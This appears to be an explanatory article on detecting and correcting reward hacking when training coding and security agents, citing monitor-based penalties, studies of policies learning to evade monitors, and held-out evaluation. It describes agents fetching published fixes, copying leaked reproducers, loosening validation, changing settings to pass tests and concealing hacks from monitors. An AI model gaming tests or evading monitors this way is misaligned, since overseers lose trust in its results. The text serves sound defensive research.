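Clean replay makes tampering in the workspace useless, but attempts are still worth logging because they can reveal that a policy has started trying to bypass the task.

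### Correcting the reward during training

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to the training run. It recorded each rollout's commands, network access, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch, then searched these for known patterns such as opening the published fix. When a rollout matched a high-risk pattern, training penalised individual tokens, which can discourage the step that fetched the answer without discouraging everything else the agent did. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of recent rollouts, favouring those that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and the team added any recurring new shortcuts to the known patterns.

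The team compared the result with that of a run without the monitor on three SWE-bench variants. The third row below sums the first two.

| Average over the three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points while the share of clean passes rose by 20. A designer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the unmonitored model. But the monitor used in training also classified the model's passes, so any shortcut it couldn't recognise counts as clean.

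Xiaomi corrects the reward. For coding tasks, a grading model examines all the rollouts in a group together. When the evidence confirms that a rollout depended on a leaked or external answer, its reward becomes 0 before the algorithm computes the group average. Suppose 3 of 16 rollouts on the image library build the overlong run, 5 copy a reproducer that the cleanup missed, and 8 fail. If the evidence confirms the copying, those 5 rollouts get a reward of 0.

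| Treatment of the five copies | Honest passes | Copies | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Set the reward to 0 | +0.81 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Drop them from the group | +0.73 | no update | −0.27 |

Setting the reward to 0 treats a copy as an ordinary failure. Dropping suspected copies is safer when the evidence is only suggestive, as when a submission shares dozens of free bytes with the stored reproducer. With a reward of 0, an honest rollout that the grader wrongly flags would move from +0.81 to about −0.13, since the group would have only two passes left.

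### Does punishing hacks teach concealment?

A correction applies only to the hacks that somebody detects. Suppose a monitor catches a share $d$ of hacks and subtracts a penalty $c$ from each one it catches. A hack that would otherwise always earn 1 then earns on average

$$(1-d) - dc$$

With $d = 90\%$ and no extra penalty, the hack still earns 0.1 on average, which is more than honest work earns on a task the policy solves 5% of the time. With a penalty of $c = 1$, the average drops to −0.8, so hacking is no longer worthwhile on average. But each update acts on individual rollouts. The 10% of hacks that escape detection keep the full reward, so training reinforces whatever distinguishes them from the ones that were caught. If they escaped because the monitor reads them poorly, the policy can learn to produce more like them.

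In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and Engels (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments that allowed reward hacking: coding, medical chat and writing biographies. In the coding environment, the model learned to evade highly accurate monitors of both its text and its internal activations. Monitors that gave the policy more signal to learn from were better at suppressing hacking, but the policy also evaded them more often.

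Correcting rewards can still help. Some of the improved interventions that Wong and Engels tried in the medical and biography environments reduced hacking to its level before training. Adding easier problems also reduced hacking in the coding environment. This fits the formula above, since a higher honest success rate makes a risky shortcut less attractive.

The larger runs are also somewhat encouraging. In the Qwen Team's run, updating the patterns during training kept detected shortcuts rare, and Xiaomi's confirmed hacks stayed below 2%. Both results cover only what the monitors caught, so neither rules out concealed hacks. Xiaomi has better evidence from separate audits of code quality. Policies trained without the grading model increasingly suppressed errors, loosened validation and changed settings to suit the tests, whereas those trained with it tended to write smaller patches that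 stayed within the request. The grading model also rewarded quality directly, so removing the reward for hacks may explain only part of the difference.

Some hacks are hard to see even when nobody has trained the model against a monitor. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat. Where the models' reasoning was visible, 28% of the hacks came with no explicit justification. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these, so it makes sense to base detection on commands, file access and network requests, which the sandbox can record without relying on the agent's account.

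Once designers close a loophole, the agent can't use it and so has no exploit to hide. Thaman hardened the environments with stricter output formats, step-by-step verification, protected grading files and less file access. The rate of hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless designers keep improving the environments.

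In a crash-rewarded environment, I would treat a detected hack mainly as evidence of a fault to repair, and correct the affected rewards until the repair is made. The designer should also keep a second, independent monitor whose output never affects the reward. If the first monitor flags fewer hacks while the second flags as many as before, the policy is probably learning to evade the first.

### Held-out tasks with a stricter check

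Designers can also measure success on tasks that the policy never trains on. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* why a high training score isn't enough. They trained a small model to gain administrator rights on a Linux machine from an ordinary account. The verifier checked whether the agent had obtained a random secret that only the administrator could read, a result that is hard to fake.

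Software generated the machines from ten families of weakness. The held-out machines came from the same families but used different programs, passwords and file locations. The team trained the model for 1,000 steps with each of four rewards and tested it on held-out machines every 100 steps.

| Reward | Held-out success at the chosen checkpoint | Held-out success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
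| Administrator access only | 88% | 83% |
| Plus a bonus for using few rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Plus a small bonus for low running time | 90% | 87% |
| Plus both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training machines stayed high throughout. The bonus for using few rounds encouraged the model to try familiar exploits before seeing evidence that they would work. This was quick on the training machines but transferred poorly. A bug finder with a similar bonus might learn to submit a standard malformed file before reading the source.

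The table overstates the declines somewhat, because each figure comes from 100 runs and the first column shows a checkpoint chosen for doing well. The fall from 88% to 83% could be chance, but the fall from 90% to 75% is too large to dismiss. The separate effect of the bonus, an eight-point drop at the end of training, is less certain.

Held-out tasks need a stricter verifier as well as new bugs. If the verifier has a loophole that works on every task, a policy that has learned it will pass the held-out tasks too. The designer can grade each held-out submission twice, once with the training verifier and once with a stricter check that would take too long to run on every rollout, such as a canary on a carefully checked build or a review by a person.

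| Measurement | Example result |
|---|---|
| Training tasks, training verifier | 80% |
| Held-out tasks, training verifier | 70% |
| Held-out tasks, stricter check | 55% |

The 10-point gap between the first two results is the sign of memorisation described earlier, provided the two sets are equally difficult. The 15-point gap between the last two comes from submissions that the training verifier accepted and the stricter check rejected. Ding and Wu's rescoring of the GLM-5.3 run measured this second kind of gap for a finished model. During training, the designer should compute it at every checkpoint, since a growing gap means the policy is improving faster at satisfying the verifier than at finding bugs. With 400 held-out tasks, a gap of 6.5 points has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, so small changes between checkpoints could be noise.

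The choice of held-out tasks affects what designers can learn from the comparison. Normann and colleagues left one family of weakness, Docker escapes, out of training. On a final benchmark, their model solved all 10 runs of each scenario from a family it had trained on, but only 2 of 10 runs of the Docker scenario within the round limit. For bug finding, the held-out set should therefore include projects and bug types that the training tasks lack, as well as new bugs in familiar projects.

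Designers should also test the environment with harder bugs. When Thaman made the honest solution longer without adding opportunities to cheat, the rate of hacking rose for all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, a rise that could be chance on its own, and OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. So even if models don't cheat when the bugs are shallow, they may cheat when the bugs are behind a checksum and several layers of parsing.

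Held-out tasks lose their value if the designer keeps using them to choose checkpoints or verifier rules, because those choices will look better on these tasks than elsewhere. Normann and colleagues used generated held-out machines to choose their reward and their checkpoint (step 300), and kept the final benchmark out of every training decision. A bug-finding project can likewise set aside a final group of recent bugs and score the finished model on them once.
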